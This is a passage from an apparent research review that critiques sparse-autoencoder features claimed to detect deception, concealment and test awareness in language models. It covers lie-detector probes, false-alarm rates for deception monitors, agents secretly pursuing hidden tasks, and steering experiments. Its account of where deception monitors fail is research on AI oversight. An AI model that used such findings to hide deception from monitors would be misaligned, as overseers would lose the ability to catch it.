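There is no obvious reason for a feature for misinformation in the news to fire in a party game. It is more surprising that the two general deception features did not fire, and that the feature for falsehoods in political speech did not fire on a game made up of election speeches. The stock-trading result is weaker evidence, because GPT-4 wrote those lies and Gemma only read them.

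DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many lies they examined or how often each feature fired. They also don't compare the lies with honest speeches from the same game. The secrecy feature might fire on honest speeches too, since every player has a hidden identity. The experiment is good evidence that a feature labeled as deception won't necessarily fire on lies, but it covers too few features to show that none in the dictionary would.

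A second experiment in the same paper illustrates the winner's curse. The researchers gave a Llama model 149 insider-trading prompts and compared feature activations when it made the trade with those when it refused. They selected the features with the largest differences and displayed them on the same 149 prompts, where selection alone would make them look distinctive. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that these features capture ethical decision-making, but the four they list have labels for quantity fields, securities regulation, financial transactions and trading code. We would expect such labels if the features simply responded to the details of a trade.

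### How 1,598 weak features can work together

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a lie detector from 1,598 features, which they found by searching the labels of a public dictionary for words such as "lie" and "deceit". They took each feature's highest, lowest and average activation over an answer, then trained a logistic regression to predict from these numbers whether the answer was deceptive.

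The usual score for such a detector is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. On answers not used in training, the feature-based detector scored 0.903, while an ordinary probe on the model's raw activations scored 0.993. The feature-based detector therefore ranked about 10% of pairs in the wrong order, and the ordinary probe 0.7%. If the scores follow normal distributions, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers would catch about 31% of the deceptive ones with the features and about 87% with the raw activations.

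Cundy and Gleave thought the features might have an advantage when examples were scarce, because their labels already marked them as relevant. But with only 300 training examples, the ordinary probe was still much better.

A score of 0.903 is still far better than the silent features in the lying game would suggest. One reason is that many weak features can add up to a strong detector. Suppose each of *k* features differs between lies and honest answers by *d* standard deviations, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ within each group. Their sum then differs by

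$$D = \frac{d\,\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

standard deviations. The strongest concealment feature in the analysis of the Llama model trained to hide its objective had a *d* of about 0.27, which puts 58% of pairs in the right order. A hundred independent features of that strength would have a *D* of 2.7 and put 97% of pairs in the right order. If their correlation were 0.1, the figure would be only 72%, and no number of additional features could raise it above 73%.

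This calculation would hold even if none of the features represented deception. A hundred features for evasive phrases, politeness and sentence length could add up in the same way. A useful control would be a detector built from 1,598 random features of the same dictionary, which might do nearly as well. Without that control, the score is evidence that the features together carry information about these lies, but not that their labels are right.

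*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a small Gemma model. A probe could help tell test prompts from ordinary ones, but no single feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.20 to the probe's direction. Most of the features that differed most between the two kinds of prompt responded to formatting.

Some of the information may be in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, rather than in its features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that, for one published probe, only 26% of the margin (the amount by which the probe favoured one answer over the other) survived in the SAE's reconstruction, while the other 74% was in the reconstruction error. Removing 50 relevant features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the raw activations. A detector limited to the SAE's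 features could not have used most of that probe's signal.

### Features against simple probes

The gap that Cundy and Gleave found also appears outside lie detection. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they imagined a researcher who tries five ordinary methods and feature-based probes, then keeps whichever does best on validation data. This researcher would pick a feature-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and would get a slightly lower average score on the test data than by choosing from the ordinary methods alone.

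The researchers expected features to help more in difficult conditions, but found no benefit on average when there were few examples, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered test data, such as sentences in another language, the feature-based probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

One of these tasks was to recognise whether a sentence mentions a living room. The eight selected features included one for living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. When Kantamneni and colleagues kept only the feature whose label seemed most relevant, the AUC on the altered sentences rose by 0.024. Doing the same on a task about whether a text answers a question raised the AUC by 0.052. Readable labels can thus help researchers remove accidental matches, even when the features give a less accurate detector overall.

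Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that simple probes also beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Partly for this reason, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

Newer results are mostly similar. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data in which the true features are known, so imperfect labels can't explain a poor result. It measures F1, which combines the share of real activations a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Simple probes averaged 0.974 on the most common features, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. But *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that simple probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

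Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared the two approaches on lies. They trained both kinds of probe on the same 1,000 examples, using one layer of Gemma-2-27B and a dictionary of 131,072 features. They tested the probes on four kinds of lie from a different source. The table gives the AUC of logistic regression. For the last column, they trained a new probe on half of the test set and scored it on the other half, using activations read after they asked the model whether it had just been deceptive.

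| Kind of lie | Raw activations | Dictionary features | Raw activations, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that features perform similarly to raw activations. But neither did better than guessing on three of the four kinds of lie, so there was little performance to compare. They also ran no significance tests, so the small differences between the columns could be noise.

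In the bottom row, both detectors did worse than guessing, usually giving honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. A detector trained on invented facts may score a flat "I don't know how to do that" as honest. The last column shows that the activations contained information about these lies, so the probes struggled mainly because what they had learned from one kind of lie did not carry over well to another.

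Ordinary probes now do this much better when trained on far more varied data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the model should have known was false. They tested probes trained on these transcripts on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. The probes kept improving as the training data grew to the full set of about 153,000 transcripts. On a large Qwen model, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions.

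They also compared two models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was a lie from one model and true from the other. The wording therefore could not distinguish the lie from the truth, but a probe caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials. The probe's results were less consistent across eight models with different hidden goals, with scores ranging from 0.63 to 0.997. On those models, asking whether the last answer was truthful and comparing the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" worked about as well as the probe.

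Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test dictionary features, so we don't know whether a feature-based detector would improve as much with the same data. But their results weaken one argument for using features, that ordinary probes can't recognise unfamiliar lies.

### Trying to break a feature

Testing a feature on held-out examples measures how often it works on text that someone happened to collect. A more demanding test is to write new text designed to make the feature fail. Ma, Liang and colleagues did this for features that supposedly represent reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026).

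They began with the usual search, comparing worked solutions with ordinary web text and keeping the 100 features that differed most. They repeated this for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the words that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text with no reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became noticeably more active.

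That range includes small effects. In the 14 combinations that Ma and colleagues describe in most detail, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect, meaning a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Because they tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by its strongest response, the winner's curse probably makes some features look more dependent on single words than they are.

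They then tested 248 of the surviving features. A language model proposed what each feature was responding to and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that should still activate the feature, and it counted if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the original examples. The other was a rewording of a worked solution that kept the reasoning, and it counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three of each. Many features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", and none of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

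Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. In their simplified model, a sparsity penalty shrinks every component of an activation by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero. Suppose that amount is 0.3. A cue word that always contributes a strength of 1 in the same direction is reduced to 0.7. If reasoning also has a strength of 1 but varies across 100 directions, a typical component is only 0.1, and about 99.7% of the components become zero, so the dictionary loses almost all of the reasoning. Deception may be just as varied, since people and models can lie in many ways.

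None of the 248 features passed, but the test is strict. A language model given ten attempts might find exceptions to almost any feature, including a useful one. Putting a feature known to be genuine through the same procedure would show whether anything can pass. Ma and colleagues also say their findings don't rule out reasoning spread over many features, which is how the detector with 1,598 features might work for deception.

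The same test for a deception feature would have roughly these steps:

| Test | A reasoning feature should | A deception feature should |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Fire more on worked solutions than on ordinary text | Fire more on lies than on honest answers |
| Cue words | Stay quiet when "therefore" appears in ordinary text | Stay quiet when "secretly" or "trust me" appears in an honest answer |
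| Lookalikes | Stay quiet on text that only sounds like a worked solution | Stay quiet on a true denial or an honest account of a fraud |
| Rewording | Still fire when the solution uses different words | Still fire when the lie uses different words |

Testing a deception feature takes one more step, because the same sentence can be honest or a lie. For example, a model's statement to its user that it sent a report on Friday is true if its log shows that date and false if the log shows Monday. Researchers could change only the log and see whether the feature responds. They would also need cases in which the model repeats an error it believes, because a feature that fires on those too is tracking falsehood rather than deception specifically.

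Nobody appears to have published this test for deception features. The strongest concealment feature in the Llama analysis responds to stock phrases, so it might be detecting only cue words. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) describes a related method that would help with labels. It tests a label against sentences that closely resemble the ones that activate the feature. These comparisons are better at exposing labels that are too broad, a common fault.

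### Rare lies and false alarms

Even a feature that passed all these tests could be hard to use as a monitor, because serious deception is presumably rare. Suppose it occurs in 1 of every 10,000 transcripts, and a detector catches every case but also flags 1% of honest transcripts. In a million transcripts, the detector would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag 9,999, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

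If *s* is the share of deceptive transcripts the detector catches, *f* the share of honest ones it flags and π the share of all transcripts that are deceptive, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this formula to detectors described above and to one from *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents that deceive under pressure. The figures for Cundy and Gleave's detector assume that its scores are normally distributed.

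| Detector | Lies caught | False alarms | Correct alarms if 1 in 100 transcripts is deceptive | Correct alarms if 1 in 10,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 100% | 1% | 50% | 1.0% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, identical denials | 94% | 3% | 24% | 0.3% |
| Cundy and Gleave, 1,598 features | 31% | 1% | 24% | 0.3% |
| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 22% | 0.3% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 16% | 0.2% |

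The *AgentDecept* probe has a high AUC (0.979), but halving its false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% cut the share of lies it caught by two thirds, so a smaller share of its alarms was correct at the stricter threshold. The false-alarm rate is per turn, while the share of lies caught is per transcript. If turns were independent, a detector that flags 2% of honest turns would flag about a third of honest 20-turn transcripts at least once, so the figures in the table are optimistic for long conversations.

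Monitoring more features also produces more false alarms. If a team monitored 43 concealment features and each fired independently on a random 1% of honest transcripts, at least one would fire on about 35% of honest transcripts.

If 1 in 10,000 transcripts is deceptive, even a detector that catches every lie needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 for half its alarms to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 30,000 honest transcripts with no false alarms. Few of the tests of deception features have used close to that many.

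A detector with 1% false alarms can still help choose which transcripts to examine more closely. It reduces a million transcripts to about 10,000, and a second, independent check with the same error rates would reduce those to about 200, half of them deceptive. But the two checks have to make different mistakes. If both respond to stock phrases, the second will flag most of the honest transcripts that the first flagged.

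## Does changing the feature change the behaviour

A fiction feature can look like a deception feature if all the examples of lying in a search come from novels. Steering and ablation avoid this problem because the researcher runs the same prompt twice and changes only the feature, so any systematic difference in the output must come from that change. Many researchers therefore treat a successful intervention as confirmation that the search found the right feature.

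Interventions can still mislead. Steering hard enough in almost any direction will disturb a model, and people often judge the result by reading a few outputs. A researcher who steers with one feature after another until the model lies has run a second search, which can also produce false discoveries. Even a real effect doesn't prove the label is right, since steering with a fiction feature might make a model lie because characters in fiction lie.

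### What activations can't reveal

Suppose two features, A and B, always fire together at the same strength, and the model's answer depends only on B. A's activation will predict the answer perfectly, but steering with A will not change the answer.

Guo and colleagues give an example of this kind alongside their proof that activation data can't, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. The activations on any set of prompts differ from one another only in certain directions. Let *F*(**x**) be the model's output when its activations are **x**, let **x**₁ be the activations on one of the prompts, and let **ζ** be any direction perpendicular to all the observed differences. Now imagine a second model with the output

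$$F_\zeta(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) + \boldsymbol{\zeta}\cdot(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_1)$$

On every observed prompt, the added term is zero and the two models behave identically. But if a researcher steers by adding **u** to the activations, the effects on the two models differ by **u**·**ζ**, which can be any number unless **u** lies entirely within the observed directions. Correlations, p-values and probe results from the observed prompts are the same for both models, so they can't determine the size or sign of the steering effect.

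Using more prompts narrows the gap because they cover more directions. Guo and colleagues grouped their prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 in a group, and a typical steering push lay almost entirely outside the directions its group covered. But anyone with access to the model can estimate the effect of a small push in any direction by calculating the gradient, as Templeton and colleagues did for their attribution method.

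Guo and colleagues compared gradients with probes on four models by ablating single features. When ablation changed how likely the answer was, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and probes in only 17–35%. Random guessing would be right about half the time. But the comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage, because a prediction of no change counted as wrong and many features never fired on the last token, the only one the probe read.

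In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that ranked first in a statistical search barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their main results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

Gradients accurately predicted the effects of small pushes to a feature, but at five times the feature's maximum activation, most predictions were wrong by more than half. Templeton and colleagues used that strength when they steered Claude with the secrecy feature and it produced a plan to lie. Researchers have to run an intervention this large to find out what it does.

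### Matched controls for ablation

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often a feature chosen from its activations also passes an ablation test. The researchers trained dictionaries on two layers of each of two small Pythia models. They assigned each feature a simple concept, the next token most over-represented when the feature fired, and chose the 150 features from each dictionary with the strongest over-representation.

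They then ablated each feature on text that had played no part in choosing it. If a feature really helps the model predict a certain token, removing it should damage predictions of that token more than other predictions. Let Δ*L_C* be the rise in prediction error where the concept occurs and Δ*L*_¬*C* the rise elsewhere. The test score is the difference divided by its standard error:

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}\left[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\right]}$$

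A feature passed if its score exceeded 1.96 and ablating it made predictions of its own concept worse. For comparison, the researchers ablated other features from the same dictionary that fired about as often and as strongly but had a different top concept.

Of the 405 chosen features testable in this way, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. General damage from removing an active feature can't explain this roughly 90-fold difference. But 55% of the chosen features failed, although their associations with the concept were among the strongest in the dictionary.

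Some of those features may have failed because the test missed their effects. To check how often the test misses real effects, the researchers ablated directions they had built from gradients to affect the concept. In the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90% of these directions, and 40% of the chosen features passed. If the test were equally sensitive to features, about 44% of them would have a real effect on their concept. Features with weaker effects would be harder to detect, so the true share could be higher. In the larger model, ablating the gradient directions often had the wrong effect, so we don't know how many real effects the test missed there.

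Some features did better in the opposite test, in which the researchers switched features on where they were normally inactive. 65% passed this test, and 70% passed at least one of the two. The remaining 30% were strongly associated with their concepts but passed neither test.

This method would be harder to apply to deception. Nearly a third of the 600 features dropped out because their concept occurred too rarely in the test text, and serious deception would probably be too rare as well. No single token marks a lie, so researchers would also need many labelled lies to measure the effect of an ablation.

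### Features that read and features that write

A feature can respond to a concept without affecting what the model writes about it, or affect what the model writes about a concept without responding to it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sort features by whether they mainly respond to the input or affect the output. Guo and colleagues cite this study among others as evidence that the same feature rarely does both.

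*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows how this can happen in a toy model where all the concepts are known. The model compresses 32 concepts into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. For each of the 22, Bal found the dictionary feature with the most similar direction, presented the concept alone 500 times, and checked whether the feature fired. Bal also measured the effects of ablating and steering the feature.

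In a deliberately degraded dictionary, 17 of the 22 features matched to a concept (77%) never fired when that concept was present. The abstract says this was true of up to 77% of features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to their concept, but the detailed results don't support that. The 22 matches were counted regardless of similarity, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as reaching 0.90. When Bal repeated the experiment with more reproducible code, three of the 18 features that reached 0.90 in the degraded dictionary (17%) never fired when their concept was present, compared with two of 22 (9%) in a well-trained dictionary.

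Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, with a lower similarity threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of those seven features never fired. With so few matches, the true share of matching features that never fire could be from under 1% to 58%.

In the toy model, some pairs of concepts share one direction with opposite signs. The silent features in the well-trained dictionary came from such pairs, for which it had learned a single feature. Because a feature's activation can't be negative, this feature fired for one concept and never for the other. Ablating it when the other concept was present had no effect, as it was already off. But when Bal pushed the activations in the reverse direction, the other concept's output rose. Across the five cases in the two dictionaries, steering moved the intended concept 143 to 310 times as much as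 it moved the others on average.

If a language model represented honesty and deception as opposite ends of one direction, a dictionary might contain a single feature that fires only on honesty. That feature would be inactive during every lie, so ablating it then would change nothing, but pushing it below zero might still make the model lie. A successful steering experiment is therefore poor evidence that a feature would work as a lie detector. A feature that detects lies well may also be useless for preventing them.

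### Large pushes

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found that the results of steering Llama 3.1 varied greatly with the layer, the steering strength and the context. When they applied strong negative steering to every feature in one layer whose label contained "coffee", some outputs were strings of word fragments and symbols. A researcher who checked only that the output didn't mention coffee would count these as successes.

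*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a case in which strengthening a feature reduced the behaviour named in its label. The feature, from a small Qwen model, was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" and fires on phrases in which a model points out that it is an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer, but none did at the strongest upward steering. At half that strength, the model replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Someone who tested only one strength would have seen only one of these behaviours and might have mistaken it for the meaning of the feature.

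Steering with several features at once can do damage that none of them does alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in the Qwen model that they could suppress one at a time without harming its recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three at once, the model wrote grammatical sentences with placeholders instead of content.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared changing the three features with random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs with the three features and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions, so the size of the distortion can't fully explain the effect. But all 72 outputs came from one set of three features, so the comparison can't show how often another set would have the same effect. They did find similar differences in two other models.

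The random directions also did damage, cutting the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. The usual automatic checks, which look for repeated loops and abnormal lengths, missed much of the damage. They found no broken text at some settings where vocabulary variety had fallen to a third of normal. Steering can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks even when it improves the intended safety behaviour, as in work by O'Brien and colleagues cited in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026).

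### Personal data and random features

A random direction is a useful but incomplete control, because a feature's direction can disturb a model in ways that a random direction doesn't. Other features from the same dictionary are a stricter control. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used both controls in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* to test whether suppressing a feature can stop a model from revealing personal data.

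They trained three models on invented medical notes that included patients' names, ID numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. With three layers per model and four kinds of data, they had 36 cases. In each case they picked the feature that, when suppressed, most reduced the probability of the correct data for 10 patients, then tested it on 50 others. They suppressed a feature by subtracting twice its contribution to the activations. The random controls changed the activations at the same positions and by the same amount, but in a different direction.

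Suppression worked in 17 of the 36 cases when judged only by the probability of the personal data. Lee and colleagues then also required the correct data to move down the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and both effects to be at least five times as large as with random directions. Only one case passed. When they lowered the threshold from five times to twice, three passed.

For four of the cases involving names, they also pushed along the directions of 20 other features from the same dictionary.

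| Model and layer | Change in log-probability, chosen feature | Average change, 20 other features | Other features with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

Only the feature in Llama's layer 16 passed every requirement. Suppressing it cut the probability of each token in a name to about a third, while suppressing the other features had almost no effect. The effect held in all nine prompt formats, including one in Korean, and the model's scores on three question-answering benchmarks changed by at most one point. This feature's success shows that the requirements could be met.

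At Llama's layer 8, the chosen feature reduced the probability of names more than four times as much on the log scale. Its effect was also more than twice that of fully random directions. But most of the other features had an even larger effect, so the chosen one was not special. In Gemma, all 20 other features had a larger effect than the chosen one. Suppressing the chosen features in Gemma and Qwen also lowered those models' benchmark scores by 12 to 34 points, which suggests that the interventions damaged the models generally.

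Lee and colleagues also tested features they had chosen by how often they fired just before the personal data. They ablated each feature and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct data remained. For 146 of 150 features (97.3%), the result was within a factor of two of a random control. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ablating a feature responsible for 40% of the preference would leave 60% of it, which is within a factor of two of a control that did nothing.

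Personal names are an easier target than deception because the researchers knew exactly which tokens the model should avoid and could measure their probability directly. If a feature's apparent effect can be an artifact of the intervention even here, experiments that test whether an answer seems deceptive need controls at least as strict.

### When steering is the search

Suppose a strong push along an arbitrary feature makes a model say something alarming 1% of the time. A researcher who tries 100 unrelated features then has a 63% chance of finding at least one that seems to work, and one who tries 1,000, as OpenAI did in its search for persona features, should expect to find about 10. Trying several strengths for each feature raises these numbers. Researchers can correct for this by applying a multiple-testing procedure to the intervention results themselves, as Khera did with ablations,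 but they have to count every feature and strength they tried.

The same problem affects comparisons of selection methods. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered with the 100 features that a statistical score ranked highest. They then kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from the next 100 in the ranking. Some of the 32 mixed sets steered better than the original. This suggests a high score doesn't guarantee a strong effect, although the winner's curse could also explain the result.

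### The 112 deception features

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) used steering to decide which features counted as deception features. They studied Qwen3-4B with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict the output of one part of a layer from its input. Their list has 112 entries but only 108 different features, because one appears three times and two others appear twice.

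The experiment used 100 prompts that gave the model a secret word and told it, for example, that the word "needs to stay hidden". A user then asked for the word. Lim and colleagues counted an answer as deceptive if it withheld the word and non-deceptive if it revealed the word. When the model withheld the word, it was following an instruction to keep a secret, which it could do without saying anything false. Only two of the 112 labels mention deception, and more than a quarter are simply "secret".

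To find the features, the researchers traced the model's computation from words in the prompt, such as "hidden" and "private", to its answer and noted any features related to concealment, secrecy or negation. They then steered each feature, turning it down if the model had kept the secret and up if the model had revealed it. They added a feature to the list if steering it flipped the answer.

They repeated this on multiple prompts but don't report how many features they tried and rejected. If one flipped answer was enough to count as success, the standard was low, because each additional prompt gave an irrelevant feature another chance to flip an answer.

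The researchers then steered with the ten features that appeared in the most prompts, and with the two of these that had the most connections to the others. Those two had the labels "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality".

| Features steered | Pushed down: kept secrets that the model now revealed | Pushed up: kept secrets that the model now revealed | Pushed up: revealed secrets that the model now kept |
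|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common | 100% | 50% | 21% |
| Two most connected | 100% | Not reported | 17.3% |
| Pairs from the other eight, on average | 45.8% | Not reported | 3.7% |

The 50% in the top row makes the 100% beside it less impressive. If these features make the model keep secrets, pushing them up should not make it reveal half of the secrets it was keeping. An upward push was more than twice as likely to make the model reveal a secret it had been keeping as to make it keep one it had been revealing. A simple explanation is that strong pushes in either direction often stop the model from following its instructions, including the instruction to keep a secret, so it just answers the question.

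The pushes were strong. Lim and colleagues added or subtracted five times the feature's own activation, so a downward push took a feature from its normal value to minus four times that value, whereas switching it off would take it to zero. They acknowledge as a limitation that they had no time to try other strengths.

The paper compares the ten features with 100 random groups of ten and reports a p-value below 0.001. But the random groups came from the rest of the same list, so every feature in them had already flipped an answer. The comparison therefore tests whether the ten most common features have more effect than others on the list, while controlling for the effect of steering with ten secrecy-related features at once. It can't show whether features on the list have more effect than unrelated features, such as those for cookery or French grammar.

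The control groups also probably received weaker steering overall than the target features. Steering was proportional to a feature's activation, so a feature that was inactive on a prompt received none. The ten target features were the ones that appeared in the most prompts, from 55 to 95 of the 100, while the control features appeared in fewer.

The reported p-values are also too small. A result that beats all 100 control groups has a p-value of 1 in 101, or about 1%. The researchers compared the two most connected features with the 28 possible pairs of the other eight and again reported a p-value below 0.001, but the lowest possible p-value from ranking was 1 in 29, or 3.4%.

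Lim and colleagues report no baseline for random directions, unrelated features or rerunning the same prompt without steering. If the model sometimes gives a different answer on a rerun, some of the flips were not caused by steering. Answers in this experiment seem to have been easy to flip, since pushing down an average control pair made the model reveal almost half of its secrets.

The pair of most connected features did clearly better than that, and general disruption may not explain the difference. But the prompts contained words such as "hidden" and "confidential", and a feature labelled "secrets/confidentiality" probably helps the model read them. Pushing it far below zero may be much like deleting the user's request for secrecy from the prompt. The effect on the answer would then be real and specific, but the feature would represent that request, not a decision by the model to deceive.

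A better experiment would first run every prompt several times without steering, to measure how often the answer changes by itself. It would then steer by the same amount with unrelated features that are equally active on the same prompts. To test for general disruption, the researchers could add a harmless instruction, such as answering in capital letters, and check whether the model still follows that instruction when it reveals the secret. They would also need prompts in which nobody asks for secrecy and the model has its own reason to lie, such as hiding a mistake from its user.

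## Which reported features would survive

No reported deception or danger feature has yet passed both a correction for the size of the search and an intervention with matched controls. OpenAI's toxic persona feature and most of the 43 concealment features pass the correction. The 112 features chosen by steering fail as deception features, and we can't judge the rest from what researchers have published.

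Nobody appears to have recounted the features from a laboratory's search using corrected p-values. The nearest thing is a tally in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online commentary on the Claude 3 Sonnet study by Templeton and colleagues. The study's appendix lists 90 safety features, 22 from the smallest dictionary and 68 from the largest. The commentary found relatives among the 68 for only seven of the 22, and took this as evidence that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features. A reader objected that the list isn't exhaustive, and gave 80% odds that at least some of the missing features exist in the largest dictionary. The reader was probably right about the list, since it has no features from the middle dictionary, which has about 2.7 million live ones.

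The verdicts below therefore rest on new calculations, which use only published numbers.

### The evidence, case by case

| Case | Features searched | Independent examples | Selection rule | Corrected p-value possible? | Null control | Fresh examples | Intervention with matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 90 safety features | 15.5 million live, in three dictionaries | Usually a handful of prompts per set | Mostly active on positive prompts and silent on negative ones | No | None | Web passages, read but mostly not scored | No |
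| OpenAI, toxic persona feature | 2.1 million | 44 prompts, nine models | Rise in activation, then steering | Yes, from the jailbreak test | Models trained on good advice | 15,000 jailbreaks, 15,000 ordinary prompts | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, test-awareness features | Not published | Several sets of scenarios | Rise in activation, then choice by hand | No | Ordinary documents and chat | 1,000 earlier responses, predicted weakly | Ten random features |
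| Claude Opus 4.6, deception features | Not published | Not published | Contrasting pairs | No | Not published | Training transcripts, false alarms not published | No |
| 43 concealment features | 65,536 | 3,573 pairs | Bonferroni threshold | Yes | Original model, second dataset | Other releases of the same data | No |
| 112 features chosen by steering | Not published | 100 similar prompts | Steering flipped an answer | No | None | None | No, controls came from the same list |

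The cases fall into four groups:

- Survives correction and matched controls: none.
- Survives correction only: the toxic persona feature and most of the concealment features.
- Fails: the 112 steering features, as evidence about deception.
- Impossible to judge so far: the Claude features and OpenAI's other nine persona features.

The top group is empty, but the standard can be met. One feature for personal names in a Llama model passed a strict set of controls. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, 45% of features with a strong link to a particular next token passed an ablation test that almost none of their matched controls passed. The share ranged from 24% to 58% across the four layers tested.

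**OpenAI's persona features.** The toxic persona feature comes closest to the top group. Wang and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks that had played no part in its selection. In random pairs, it was more active on a role-playing jailbreak than on another kind 93% of the time. If *n* is the number of role-playing jailbreaks and the other group is much larger, the significance in sigma is roughly

$$z \approx (0.93 - 0.5)\,\sqrt{12\,n}$$

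The paper doesn't give *n*, but 20 independent prompts would be enough for 6.7 sigma, and the threshold for a search of all 2.1 million features is about 5.5 sigma. The researchers did not pick this feature as the best in the dictionary on the same prompts, but the result would therefore survive even if they had.

Prompt length might account for part of the 93%. Wang and colleagues scored each prompt by the feature's highest activation, and a longer prompt has more chances to reach a high value. They counted a jailbreak as role-playing only if it described the character in detail, which takes more words. Comparing prompts of equal length would show how much length matters.

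The researchers also measured how steering with the feature changed how well GPT-4o predicted its training examples. The model became better at predicting every bad-advice dataset and worse at almost every good-advice one. General damage would have made it worse at both, so this is good evidence for a specific effect. But a different feature for rude or reckless text might do the same. To rule this out, the researchers would need to steer with other equally active features, at the same strength and on new prompts.

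Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features similar to OpenAI's in four open-weight models. Training on bad examples strengthened features for jailbreak personas and sarcasm, and some for deception and manipulation. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The 62% is the highest of several results, so it probably overstates the same feature's effect on new prompts. Still, luck is a poor explanation for OpenAI's result, because the same kinds of feature appeared in four other models.

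OpenAI's other nine features are harder to assess. When the researchers repeated the ranking on training examples, eight of the ten were in the top 1,000, compared with about 0.005 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. But both rankings used the same retrained models, so some of these features may rise after many kinds of training. Four of the sarcasm features also have similar directions, so the ten features are fewer than ten separate findings.

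We can correct the published p-values for the concealment features by multiplying each one by 65,536, the number of features in the dictionary. The strongest feature's corrected p-value is about 3 × 10⁻²⁵, which rules out luck. However, that feature responds to stock phrases about being an AI, so the result supports the claim that concealing answers and confessions differ in wording, but not the claim that the model has a feature for concealment.

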